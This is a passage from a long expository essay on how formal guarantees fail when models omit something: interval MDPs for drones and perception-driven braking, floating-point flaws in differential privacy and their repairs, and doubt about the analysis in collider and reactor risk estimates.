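With a mass at the edge of the range, the robust controllers met every guarantee, while the controllers that ignored the uncertainty failed to meet theirs for 6 per cent of starting points. The same force accelerates a 0.75-kilogram drone a third more than a 1-kilogram one, and in the simulated flights the drone left the safe range of speeds. The robust controllers also met their guarantees for masses well outside the mass range, where the method guarantees nothing, probably because of the extra caution in the boxes.

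The comparison shows how a wrong mass affects a guarantee, but the simulated drone obeyed the same equations as the model, apart from its mass. The experiment therefore tests the guarantees only against parameter error. Both kinds of guarantee might fail for a drone with a bent propeller, which could change the equations themselves.

Making the models robust to parameter uncertainty made them larger. In a second problem, heating a building, the largest robust model had 82 million transitions and took 8 minutes to solve, compared with 52 million and 5 minutes for the model without parameter uncertainty.

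### A car that brakes for what it sees

A neural network that detects obstacles in camera images is harder to model than a drone, because nobody can write down equations for when it will miss an obstacle. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues built an interval model of such a detector from data. In their example, a car approaching a stationary obstacle must stop in time, but it brakes only while the detector reports the obstacle.

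The model of the car's motion and brakes allows every movement that the equations permit. The detector's model is built by dividing the distance to the obstacle into bins and counting how often the detector succeeds in each bin. Two further steps make the analysis more cautious.

The first is a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin, with the chance of error shared among the bins as described above. This interval covers only the average detection rate in the bin, and a detector usually does worse at the far end. So they also fit a smooth logistic regression curve to all the data, measure how much it changes across the bin, and extend the interval by that amount in both directions.

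Their first test used an artificial detector with a known detection probability at distance x metres:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35)))

This is 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres, and the average over a bin covering those distances is about 0.5. With plenty of data, the first step might give a range from 0.48 to 0.52, which excludes the values at both ends of the bin. The second step adds about 0.245 on each side, giving 0.235 to 0.765, which easily includes every value in the bin. A bin one metre wide would need an extension of only about 0.025, but it would contain a tenth as much data, so the range from the first step would be wider.

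For a car starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the full method's range for the probability of stopping safely contained the true value at every bin width. Without the second step, the range contained it only with very small bins.

The second test used a real detector, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To build the model, the researchers drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second and collected 181,000 data points. To measure the car's actual safety, they ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres at 20 metres per second. The car crashed 330 times, so the probability of a crash was about 0.66 (95 per cent interval 0.62 to 0.70).

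The full method's range again contained the measured result at every bin width, while the version without the second step was right only for small bins. An earlier method treated the observed frequencies as exact, and its range never contained the true probability.

Cleaveland and colleagues also tried using the fitted logistic curve alone, with its own confidence interval. This worked almost perfectly for the artificial detector, because the true probabilities followed exactly such a curve. For YOLO11, the true probabilities did not follow a logistic curve, and the method failed at small bin widths. This kind of confidence interval accounts for uncertainty about which logistic curve is right, but it assumes that the truth is a logistic curve.

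The full method still depends on the curve, though less heavily. Its proof assumes that the true detection rate changes within a bin by no more than the curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this assumption largely held in their tests, and they leave a theoretical study for later.

### What the set has to contain

Every guarantee of this kind requires the set to contain the real process. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) allows the transition probabilities to depend on everything that has happened so far. An interval MDP can therefore cover a process with memory, as long as the probability of each next state, given the whole history, stays within the range for the present state.

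Ranges computed from counts often fail this condition because they describe an average over many histories. The generator with the weak battery, for example, had 10 wrecks in 1,180 recorded attempts, which gives a 99 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.003 to 0.018. If the engineer puts ranges like this into the three-state chain, she gets a guarantee that the chance of an eventual wreck after a misfire is at most about 0.022. The true chance is one in eleven. The guarantee is false because the probability of a wreck on each attempt after a misfire is far outside the range.

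More data would make this worse. A hundred times as many records would shrink the interval towards the average of 0.0085 and lower the guaranteed maximum to about 0.011.

The braking-car data might have a similar problem. Each approach to the Prius produced about 360 data points, taken roughly 0.6 metres apart. A detector that misses the car in one image will probably miss it in the next, almost identical one, so misses may come in runs, like the bursts of lost probes in home networks. If so, the data contain less evidence than 181,000 independent points would, and the intervals are too narrow. In CARLA the ranges still contained the measured crash rate, perhaps because they were wide for other reasons.

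A changed environment can also put the real process outside the set. Cleaveland and colleagues collected their data at 6 metres per second and tested at 20, and the model still worked. This was reasonable to expect, since the detector processes single images and the scene was the same. But the intervals do not account for a grey lorry in fog, however many images of a red Prius were used to compute them.

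*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) builds interval models from observations, without requiring the system's equations or the shape of the noise. The method needs a lot of data, because halving its estimation error takes about 32 times as many observations for a system with two variables and about 8,000 times as many for one with ten. It still assumes that the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise and that the recorded variables describe the state completely, so it would not detect the generator's battery.

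An engineer who knows what her model leaves out can sometimes widen the set to include it. In the heating problem, Badings and colleagues wanted to keep five rooms within 2.5 degrees of 21 °C for five hours. A model of all five rooms was too large, and even a two-room version ran out of memory. They therefore modelled each room alone, which is a structural error because heat flows between rooms. But while every room stays in the permitted band, two neighbours can differ by at most 5 degrees, so they allowed for any heat flow that such a difference could cause. The simplified model then covers the real building, but it is somewhat more cautious. The same method would cover a steady wind pushing on the drone if the wind's maximum strength were known.

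An engineer may also find out from the data that the set is wrong. Suppose a rover has two channels with reliabilities a and b, and its messages succeed with probability a at one site, b at a second, and (a + b)/2 at a third. If the measured ranges are 0.88 to 0.92 at the first site and 0.78 to 0.82 at the second, the probability at the third should be between 0.83 and 0.87. If the range measured there is 0.70 to 0.74, no values of a and b fit all three sites. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that if their model is right, such a contradiction occurs with probability at most 0.001 at the confidence level they use, so a contradiction is strong evidence of misspecification. The same data would not contradict a model with a separate interval for each site.

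The check can miss a contradiction, though, because Schnitzer and colleagues first pool the data for all transitions that their model treats as identical, and only then compute ranges. If an engineer did this for the generator, she would pool first attempts with later ones, and the averaging would hide the contradiction. To find it, she would have to keep the two separate, which requires some suspicion that they differ.

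### Why it matters whether a range includes zero

Suppose a drone searching for its charging pad has a chance between 0.001 and 0.1 of finding it at each step. With no limit on search time, the drone will find the pad with probability 1, however the chance varies within that range. If the lower bound is 0 instead of 0.001, the chance could be 0 at every step, so the guaranteed probability of ever finding the pad drops from 1 to 0.

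Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition either has a lower bound above zero or is impossible. Nature can then change how likely a transition is but cannot remove it. As a result, questions about what happens with probability 1 have the same answer for every model in the set, and a verifier can answer them with methods for ordinary MDPs. In an unstable model, nature can remove transitions, so the verifier has to solve a harder game against it. Bahmani and colleagues tested their algorithms for stable models on drone and space shuttle models with up to 14.9 million transitions, after checking that each was stable.

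Many other methods rely on the same condition. Cleaveland and colleagues require positive lower bounds for their braking car, and so do He and Parker for their multi-agent models.

Data alone may not settle whether a lower bound is positive. For 10 failures in 1,000 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 0.004 and Hoeffding's at 0, so the choice of formula can decide whether a model is stable. For an event that nobody has observed, every sound interval must start at 0. Schnitzer and colleagues mention the common workaround of replacing that 0 with a tiny positive number, but this requires the engineer to know already which transitions are possible.

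Bahmani and colleagues note that models learned from experience are naturally stable, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. But these models omit any possible transition that nobody has observed. If the engineer adds one with a probability range that starts at zero, the model becomes unstable, and if she leaves it out, the set of models does not contain the real process.

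Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that no way of using samples avoids this difficulty. In their example, a system either reaches its target at once or enters a waiting state, from which it moves to the target with probability ε at each later step. As with the charging pad, the system is certain to reach the target if ε is above zero, but may wait forever if ε is zero. The data from the two cases look the same until someone sees the system leave the waiting state.

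Suppose the system enters the waiting state half the time and the engineer wants 99 per cent confidence. She needs at least 3.9 million samples if ε is one in a million, and at least 3.9 billion if it is one in a billion. Since she doesn't know ε, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough.

She can resolve this difficulty if she knows a minimum for every nonzero probability. If no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, then after 4,600 steps in the waiting state without an exit, she can conclude with 99 per cent confidence that there is none. If there is an exit, she can collect enough data to build an accurate model and use it to calculate the average number of steps left before the target. In the model, this number falls by one per step on average. Akshay and colleagues prove that if the model is accurate enough, the calculated values also show that the real system is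 certain to reach its target. In their experiments, the values often remained valid even when the model was less accurate than the proof requires.

A designer sometimes knows such a minimum. For example, a Zeroconf device is programmed to pick each of the 65,024 addresses with equal probability. But nobody sets the probabilities for metal, weather or camera images. Assuming a minimum of 0.001 would also rule out any failure with a probability of one in a million per step, so an engineer who used it to prove that a system reaches its target would exclude the rare failures she most needs to check.

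## Differential privacy on real computers: a correct proof about the wrong arithmetic

Differential privacy, like some of the proofs about interval models, depends crucially on whether a probability is exactly zero. It is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them. The US Census Bureau, Apple, Google and Microsoft have adopted it. The proof for its basic method takes only a few lines and is correct for real numbers. But computers round numbers, and in 2012 a researcher showed that this rounding could expose an entire database.

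### A bound on ratios

Suppose a clinic publishes how many of its patients carry a certain genetic mutation. Anyone who knows the test results of every patient but one can find the last result by subtraction. To prevent this, the clinic adds a random number, called noise, to the count before publishing it.

Two databases are neighbours if one contains a single record that the other lacks. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

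P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S)

If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. An observer who gave the last patient an even chance of carrying the mutation can end up at most 52.5 per cent sure that the patient does, or does not, carry it. When the clinic publishes several statistics, their values of ε add up, so organisations set a limit on the total, called the privacy budget.

The standard method uses Laplace noise, whose probability density at x is e^(−|x|/λ)/(2λ). Its average size is λ, and for a count the clinic sets λ = 1/ε. Let a and b be the true counts in two neighbouring databases. At any published value y, the ratio of the two densities is

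e^(−|y − a|/λ) / e^(−|y − b|/λ) = e^((|y − b| − |y − a|)/λ) ≤ e^(|a − b|/λ) ≤ e^(1/λ) = e^ε

The first inequality holds because the distances from y to a and from y to b cannot differ by more than the distance between a and b. The second holds because one record changes a count by at most 1. The bound applies at every y, so it also applies to any set of values. For other statistics, λ is Δ/ε, where the sensitivity Δ is the most that one person's record can change the true answer.

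Under this definition, an output that is impossible with one database must also be impossible with every neighbouring database, because e^ε times zero is zero.

### Outputs that only one database can produce

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant decimal digits. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that Laplace noise computed in this arithmetic does not satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

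The textbook procedure draws a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −λ ln U and picks a sign at random. Imagine a toy computer that rounds everything to one decimal place and can draw only eight values of U, namely 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. With λ = 1, the noise can only have the sizes 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.1. The possible published values are:

| True count | Possible published values |
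|---|---|
| 0 | −2.1, −1.4, −1.0, −0.7, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.4, 2.1 |
| 1 | −1.1, −0.4, 0.0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4, 3.1 |

The two rows share only 0.0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. A published 0.1 proves that the count is 0, and a published 0.9 proves that it is 1. Of the 16 equally likely combinations of U and sign, 10 reveal the count. Gaps in the same places for both counts would be harmless, but the logarithm spaces the noise values unevenly, so shifting them by 1 moves the gaps.

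Real floating-point numbers have the same kind of gaps, around the sixteenth digit. Mironov compared true answers of 0 and 1 for values of λ up to 3. When λ was small, a single output ruled out one of the two databases almost every time, and the proportion never fell below 35 per cent. Even with far more noise, at a λ of one million (ε = 10⁻⁶), a single output ruled out a database almost 40 per cent of the time.

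All four general-purpose systems that Mironov examined had the flaw, including Fuzz, which had automatic sensitivity checks and fixed running times to stop other kinds of leak. In a test on another of the four, PINQ, Mironov recovered a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries and a total ε below 10⁻⁶. According to the proof, those answers could not have changed the odds about any one record by more than about one part in a million.

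### When a tiny error breaks a proof

An error that changes probabilities very little can still break a bound on their ratios. Suppose the noise is a whole number drawn from a distribution with the same exponential shape, with λ = 10, but a faulty program never returns noise beyond ±200. Ideal noise would exceed that limit about twice in a billion draws, so the total variation distance between the faulty noise and the ideal is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. But a published value of 201 is possible if the true count is 1 and impossible if it is 0. The ratio of those two probabilities is infinite, so the program is not ε-differentially private for any ε.

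A weaker definition, approximate differential privacy, tolerates this fault. It adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The faulty program satisfies this with ε = 0.1 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, the probability of the revealing value. More generally, if the real outputs are within a total variation distance t of the ideal ones for both databases, then

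P(real M(D) is in S) ≤ P(ideal M(D) is in S) + t ≤ e^ε · P(ideal M(D′) is in S) + t ≤ e^ε · P(real M(D′) is in S) + (1 + e^ε) · t

so the guarantee survives with δ = (1 + e^ε)t. The additive bounds that were nearly useless for rare collisions in home networks are therefore sufficient here, provided that δ is tiny. A large δ would be worthless, since a program that published the whole database with probability δ would also meet the definition.

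Mironov's flaw breaks even the weaker guarantee, because δ would have to be almost 0.4. The probability that floating-point noise falls below any given threshold is within roughly 10⁻¹⁶ of the ideal value. For λ = 10, a proof that the published count is within 30 of the truth 95 per cent of the time therefore still holds for all practical purposes. But the definition of privacy covers every set of outputs, including the scattered set of all values that the computer can produce from one particular count. That set has probability 1 for a database with that count and about 0.6 for its neighbour.

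The same model of the noise is thus adequate for proving that the statistics are accurate and inadequate for proving that they are private.

### An observer who looks for the gaps

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which detected that the blood pressures were not normally distributed, compares two distributions' probabilities of falling below each threshold. It would need on the order of 10³² samples of floating-point noise to detect an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in these probabilities. But an observer who knows about the gaps needs fewer than three outputs on average to rule out one of two neighbouring databases.

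A weather forecaster can accept a model that fails in rare conditions if those conditions add little to the average error. This reasoning fails when somebody can choose the conditions. Mironov gives the example of a sum in which each person can change one entry by at most 1, so its sensitivity in exact arithmetic is 1. For one database, however, raising an entry by 1 changes the computer's answer by 129. The program adds about a billion tiny negative numbers to a large one, and after the change each of them is too small to alter the rounded running total. With noise set for a sensitivity of 1 and an ε of 0.1, the true ε for this pair of databases is 12.9, which allows the probabilities of an output to differ by a factor of about 400,000 instead of 1.105.

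Nobody would come across such a database by accident, but an analyst allowed to write queries could construct one. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) found that sensitivity errors were common in practice and called them a more basic weakness than faulty noise.

An interval model treats nature as hostile to find the worst case within the ranges the verifier wrote down. An attacker on a privacy system is a real opponent who is not restricted to those ranges and can use what the model left out, in this case the last digits of the output.

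### Rounding at the right moment

Rounding the noise before adding it, for example to multiples of 2⁻³², fixes the problem for counts but not for every statistic. If an analyst asks for a statistic whose values on two neighbouring databases differ by 2⁻³³, the two sets of possible outputs have no value in common, so a single answer always reveals which of the two databases produced it.

Mironov shows that making the noise cover every floating-point number would also fail, because these numbers are closer together near zero than near −1. To publish a value between 0 and 1/2 from a true answer of 1, the computer has to add noise between −1 and −1/2, where the spacing is coarser, so it can never produce the most finely spaced values, which it can produce from a true answer of 0. With λ = 1, this would expose the true answer at least 10 per cent of the time.

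His own repair, the snapping mechanism, limits the true answer to a range from −B to B, adds the noise, and rounds the sum to a multiple of Λ, the smallest power of two that is at least λ. It then applies the same limits to the result. The grid of possible outputs is the same for every database and far coarser than the gaps.

On the toy computer, with Λ and B both equal to 1, a true count of 0 produces −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 4/16, 7/16 and 5/16. A true count of 1 produces them with probabilities 1/16, 3/16 and 12/16. Both counts can produce every output, and the largest ratio between an output's two probabilities is 4. This still exceeds the guaranteed bound of e, or 2.72, because eight values of U are too few to approximate the Laplace curve well.

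With ordinary double-precision numbers, the excess almost disappears. Mironov proves that the snapping mechanism is differentially private with

ε = 1/λ + 2⁻⁴⁹ · B/λ

if B is between λ and 2⁴⁶λ. For λ = 10 and B = 1,000, the second term is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. The price is a rounding error of up to Λ/2, which is less than λ, the average size of the noise. The proof includes the computer's rounding in the model, so it needs new premises, among them that the computer rounds each operation, including the logarithm, to the nearest floating-point number.

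The proof also assumes perfect random numbers. *Differential Privacy with Imperfect Randomness* (Dodis, López-Alt and colleagues, 2012) studies sources in which each random bit may be biased in a way that depends on the earlier bits. Mironov notes that a closely related rounding technique preserves differential privacy even with such a source, although these sources are too weak for some other cryptographic tasks.

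### Noise without fractions

Another option is to choose a model that the computer can implement exactly. Clément Canonne, Gautam Kamath and Thomas Steinke argued for this in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020). Their noise values are whole numbers, and their algorithms, which the Census Bureau uses, need only exact arithmetic with fractions. In the discrete version of Laplace noise, the probability of a whole number z is proportional to e^(−|z|/λ). The proof above applies to it almost word for word, and adding whole numbers involves no rounding.

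A program can draw such noise with λ = 10 by repeating a trial that succeeds with probability e^(−0.1) until it fails, and counting the successes. It then picks a sign at random and starts again if the result is "minus zero", because otherwise zero would come up twice as often as it should.

The number e^(−0.1) is not a fraction, but the program can produce an event with exactly that probability. For any fraction x between 0 and 1, it makes a series of draws that succeed with probability x, then x/2, then x/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The first k draws all succeed with probability x^k/k!. The chance that the failure comes at an odd-numbered draw is therefore

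(1 − x) + (x²/2! − x³/3!) + (x⁴/4! − x⁵/5!) + … = e^(−x)

A program that uses whole-number noise can still be incorrect. *Detection and Resolution of Periodic Artifacts in OpenDP's Discrete Laplace Sampler* (2026) reports that a widely used open-source library produced some values too often and others too rarely, in a regular pattern. The pattern persisted across different settings and sources of random numbers, which points to a fault in the program.

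Even a small distortion of this kind can weaken the privacy guarantee substantially. If each output's real probability is within a factor c of the correct one, the ratio of an output's probabilities under two databases can grow by a factor of up to c². With c = 1.05, an ε of 0.1 could become almost 0.2.

### A verified sampler and its premises

de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, removed this source of error by proving the program itself correct. Earlier verification tools for differential privacy had assumed a perfect supply of noise. Their system, SampCert, contains more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer. They prove that SampCert's programs for discrete Laplace and discrete Gaussian noise produce exactly the intended probabilities, and that adding this noise gives the stated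 privacy guarantee.

The proof also made the program faster. SampCert has two algorithms for Laplace noise, one quicker for small λ and the other for large λ. Because both have exactly the same output distribution, the program can switch between them without a new privacy proof. Its Gaussian sampler runs more than twice as fast as the one Canonne and his co-authors supplied. Amazon Web Services uses the samplers in its privacy products, but has not deployed SampCert's verified queries, which are harder to fit into its existing database.

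As in the dispute between Smith and Fetzer over program proofs, the theorem is about a mathematical description of the program. SampCert's remaining assumptions are few enough to list. All its randomness comes from one operation that returns a byte, and the proof assumes that the bytes are independent and that each of the 256 possible values is equally likely. In one version, 57 lines of unverified C++ connect the proved program to the machine and read the bytes from the operating system's random number generator. The C++ code does not check whether a read succeeds, so a failed read, though very unlikely, would supply whatever value was already in memory. The version Amazon uses relies instead on an automatic translator that converts the program to Python.

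The assumption about bytes is, strictly speaking, false. An operating system's generator expands a short secret seed into a long stream, so for any one publication it can produce only finitely many streams and noise values. The largest value that can be published for a count of 105 is impossible for a count of 104, so the ratio of its probabilities under the two counts is again infinite. This has no known practical consequence, because the chance of seeing such a value is negligible and cryptographers know of no feasible way to distinguish a good generator's output from uniform bytes. In practice, SampCert therefore provides the ratio bound with a tiny δ, against observers with limited computing power.

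A more serious omission is running time, since SampCert's theorems cover only the values that the program returns. In the procedure for Laplace noise described above, the number of trials is one more than the size of the noise. If the clinic publishes 107 and an observer can tell from the running time that the noise had size 3, the true count must be 104 or 110. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) demonstrated timing leaks of this kind in discrete samplers, as well as a floating-point flaw in Gaussian noise like the one Mironov had found in Laplace noise. In future work, de Medeiros and colleagues hope to prove the absence of timing leaks. For histograms, *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) offers an algorithm whose running time does not depend on chance.

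### Current practice

Most developers have dealt with the original flaw. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) lists several libraries that have adopted protections, including diffprivlib, OpenDP and the "secure mode" of Opacus. It adds that protections for floating-point noise do not remove the mismatch between a continuous model and a finite computer. Researchers have kept finding flaws of this type. *How to Break, Then Fix, Differential Privacy on Finite Computers* (Desfontaines and Haney, 2023) presented a new class of flaws that affected several open-source libraries. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) cites an audit that found multiple weaknesses in Apple's system.

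In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which describes "privacy hazards" that arise when people put the mathematics into practice. The 2023 draft, whose language the final version made more precise, strongly recommends well-tested libraries over home-made programs.

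In the draft, how serious a leak is also depends on how the system is used. NIST (2023) points out that timing is often irrelevant, because analysts cannot submit their own queries or see how long the queries take. This is true of a census office that publishes a fixed set of tables once. A company that lets outsiders query a live database has to hide the running time and watch for less obvious signals. For example, an analyst could write a query that divides by zero only if a certain person is in the data, then see whether the database reports an error. A verified sampler that is adequate for the census office can therefore be inadequate for the company.

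NIST proposes that a future standard should describe how to audit the software and test experimentally how much privacy it actually provides. NIST considers certification especially important because differential privacy guarantees are hard to explain to the non-experts who rely on them.

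## Collider and reactor safety: when doubt about the model exceeds the calculated risk

A guarantee can also fail because of an unnoticed mistake. This matters most when the calculated risk is very small, as it was for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argued that a safety report on such a risk gives only the probability of disaster assuming its analysis is sound. The chance that the analysis is unsound may be much larger than that probability.

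### Adding the chance of a mistake

Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the analysis is sound. A reader wants to know P(X), but the report estimates P(X given A). By the rules of probability,

P(X) = P(X given A) · P(A) + P(X given not-A) · P(not-A)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a report puts the probability of disaster at 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Then

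P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a lower calculated risk would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the collider's safety report, gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. A reader with the same doubts about that analysis would still put the risk at one in a million.

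Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about the analysis raises an extremely low risk estimate, even though an unnoticed mistake could also have made the calculated risk too high. When the calculated probability is that low, practically any other value would be higher. For ordinary risks the correction hardly matters, and a calculated 10 per cent stays at about 10 per cent.

### How often analyses are flawed

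Ord and colleagues argue that an analysis is sound only if its background theory is adequate, the model built from that theory is adequate, and the calculation is correct. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory was inadequate. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. An arithmetic error can make a result wrong even if the theory and the model are both adequate.

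Ord and colleagues estimate how common such failures are, starting with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical estimate puts the rate at 0.1 to 1 per cent if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this range as a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, because many are never retracted. They consider one error per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess for risk analysts, given that hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding and transcription.

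These rates give only a rough idea of the chance that a collider report is wrong. A rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. Their more relevant evidence comes from an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven. One fear was that it would create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert any matter they touched into more strangelets. An influential 1999 analysis used the observed rate of exploding stars to put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. Its premise was that collisions between cosmic rays would also make strangelets, which would collect in new stars and destroy them.

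That argument has about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk. In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

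### What happens if the analysis is wrong

P(X given not-A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues work out how low it would have to be for the LHC. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths, P(X) must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They put the chance of a serious flaw at only one in 10,000, which they consider generous, so P(X given not-A) must be below 0.15 per cent. They consider it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. They conclude that the existing safety report should not be the final word, but not that the collider is dangerous.

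A flaw in an argument for safety is not in itself a sign of danger. The gap in the RHIC case was real, yet the corrected limit was 2,000 times lower than the original. If a safety argument fails, readers fall back on the chance of disaster they would have assumed without it. An assumed chance of one in a million gives an added risk of 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one expected death, while one in a hundred gives 6,500 expected deaths. No experiment can settle which assumption is right. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record a disaster.

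Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three about black holes. First, several physical theories imply that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, if it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have been making equally dangerous black holes. Third, if black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to consume the Earth within its natural lifetime or already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) applies the same kind of reasoning to every proposed disaster, since cosmic rays have been striking stars and planets at higher energies than the LHC's for billions of years.

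Suppose each of three arguments has a one in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance that they share a mistake, such as a wrong assumption about gravity, that probability rises to about one in 1,000, and adding a fourth argument with the same weakness would not lower it.

Some critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, so not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel. They also apply their method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should accept a report's estimate of 10⁻⁹, the remaining 10 per cent chance that they are right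 raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁷.

### Reactor predictions and the accident record

Nuclear reactors provide a test of such calculations, because some have had accidents. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers calculate a reactor's core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage its fuel. They list the sequences of failures that could lead to such an accident, estimate each component's failure rate, and combine the rates.

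The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often known as WASH-1400, was the first large study of this kind. Some 60 people spent three years estimating the risks of 100 reactors. American plants of the type had then run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year) and had melted no fuel. The study estimated that core damage would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years, and it put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

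A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but found their error bounds "greatly understated", partly because the analysts could not quantify failures with a common cause. In a policy statement of 18 January, the NRC (1979) accepted this finding and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A short history, NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), says a major reactor accident rescued the study from irrelevance.

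Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by contrast, concluded that WASH-1400's average risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but agreed that its error bars were too small, by a factor of 13. By the time of a 2016 NRC report, American reactors had run for about 3,840 reactor-years with one core-damage accident. At WASH-1400's rate, the chance of at least one such accident in that period was about 17 per cent, so the record does not contradict the study. At a rate 12 times lower, the chance was 1.6 per cent.

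The worldwide record is longer and worse. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight commercial reactors with significant fuel melting in 15,247 reactor-years through 2012: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima in Japan. That is about one per 1,900 reactor-years. Manufacturers had calculated far lower frequencies for the designs they were offering to India: 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for Areva's EPR and 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for Westinghouse's AP1000. Indian officials gave 10⁻⁷ for a Russian design.

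Estimates made after Fukushima differ in which accidents they include. The NRC report *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) collects several, including three by Thomas Cochran and one by Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence.

| Estimate | Reactors with core damage | Reactor-years | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11, including early experimental reactors | 14,400 | 7.6 |
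| Cochran, 2011, only boiling-water reactors with two older types of containment | 3, all at Fukushima | 1,900 | 15.8 |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6 | 15,400 | 3.9 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | 4, at Chernobyl and Fukushima | 14,500 | 2.8 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 5.2 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 3.9 |

Rose and Sweeting get 2.7 on the same scale. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* ranks events by their cost in dollars, and so includes more than three times as many accidents as studies that use the official severity scale. The larger sample makes trends easier to study, but it includes events from the whole fuel cycle, so it does not measure core damage.

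Raju argues that Fukushima should count as three accidents, because all three reactors contribute to the total of reactor-years. This is right for estimating how many reactors suffer damage per year. But a statistical test that assumes independent accidents should count Fukushima once, since a single tsunami hit all three. At WASH-1400's rate, the expected number of accidents worldwide would have been 0.76, and the probability of six or more separate accidents would have been about 1 in 7,000. At five times that rate, the probability would have been nearly 1 in 5. WASH-1400's central estimate was therefore much too low for the world's reactors, though it was calculated for American ones and not for a plant like Chernobyl.

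### Whether old reactors say anything about new ones

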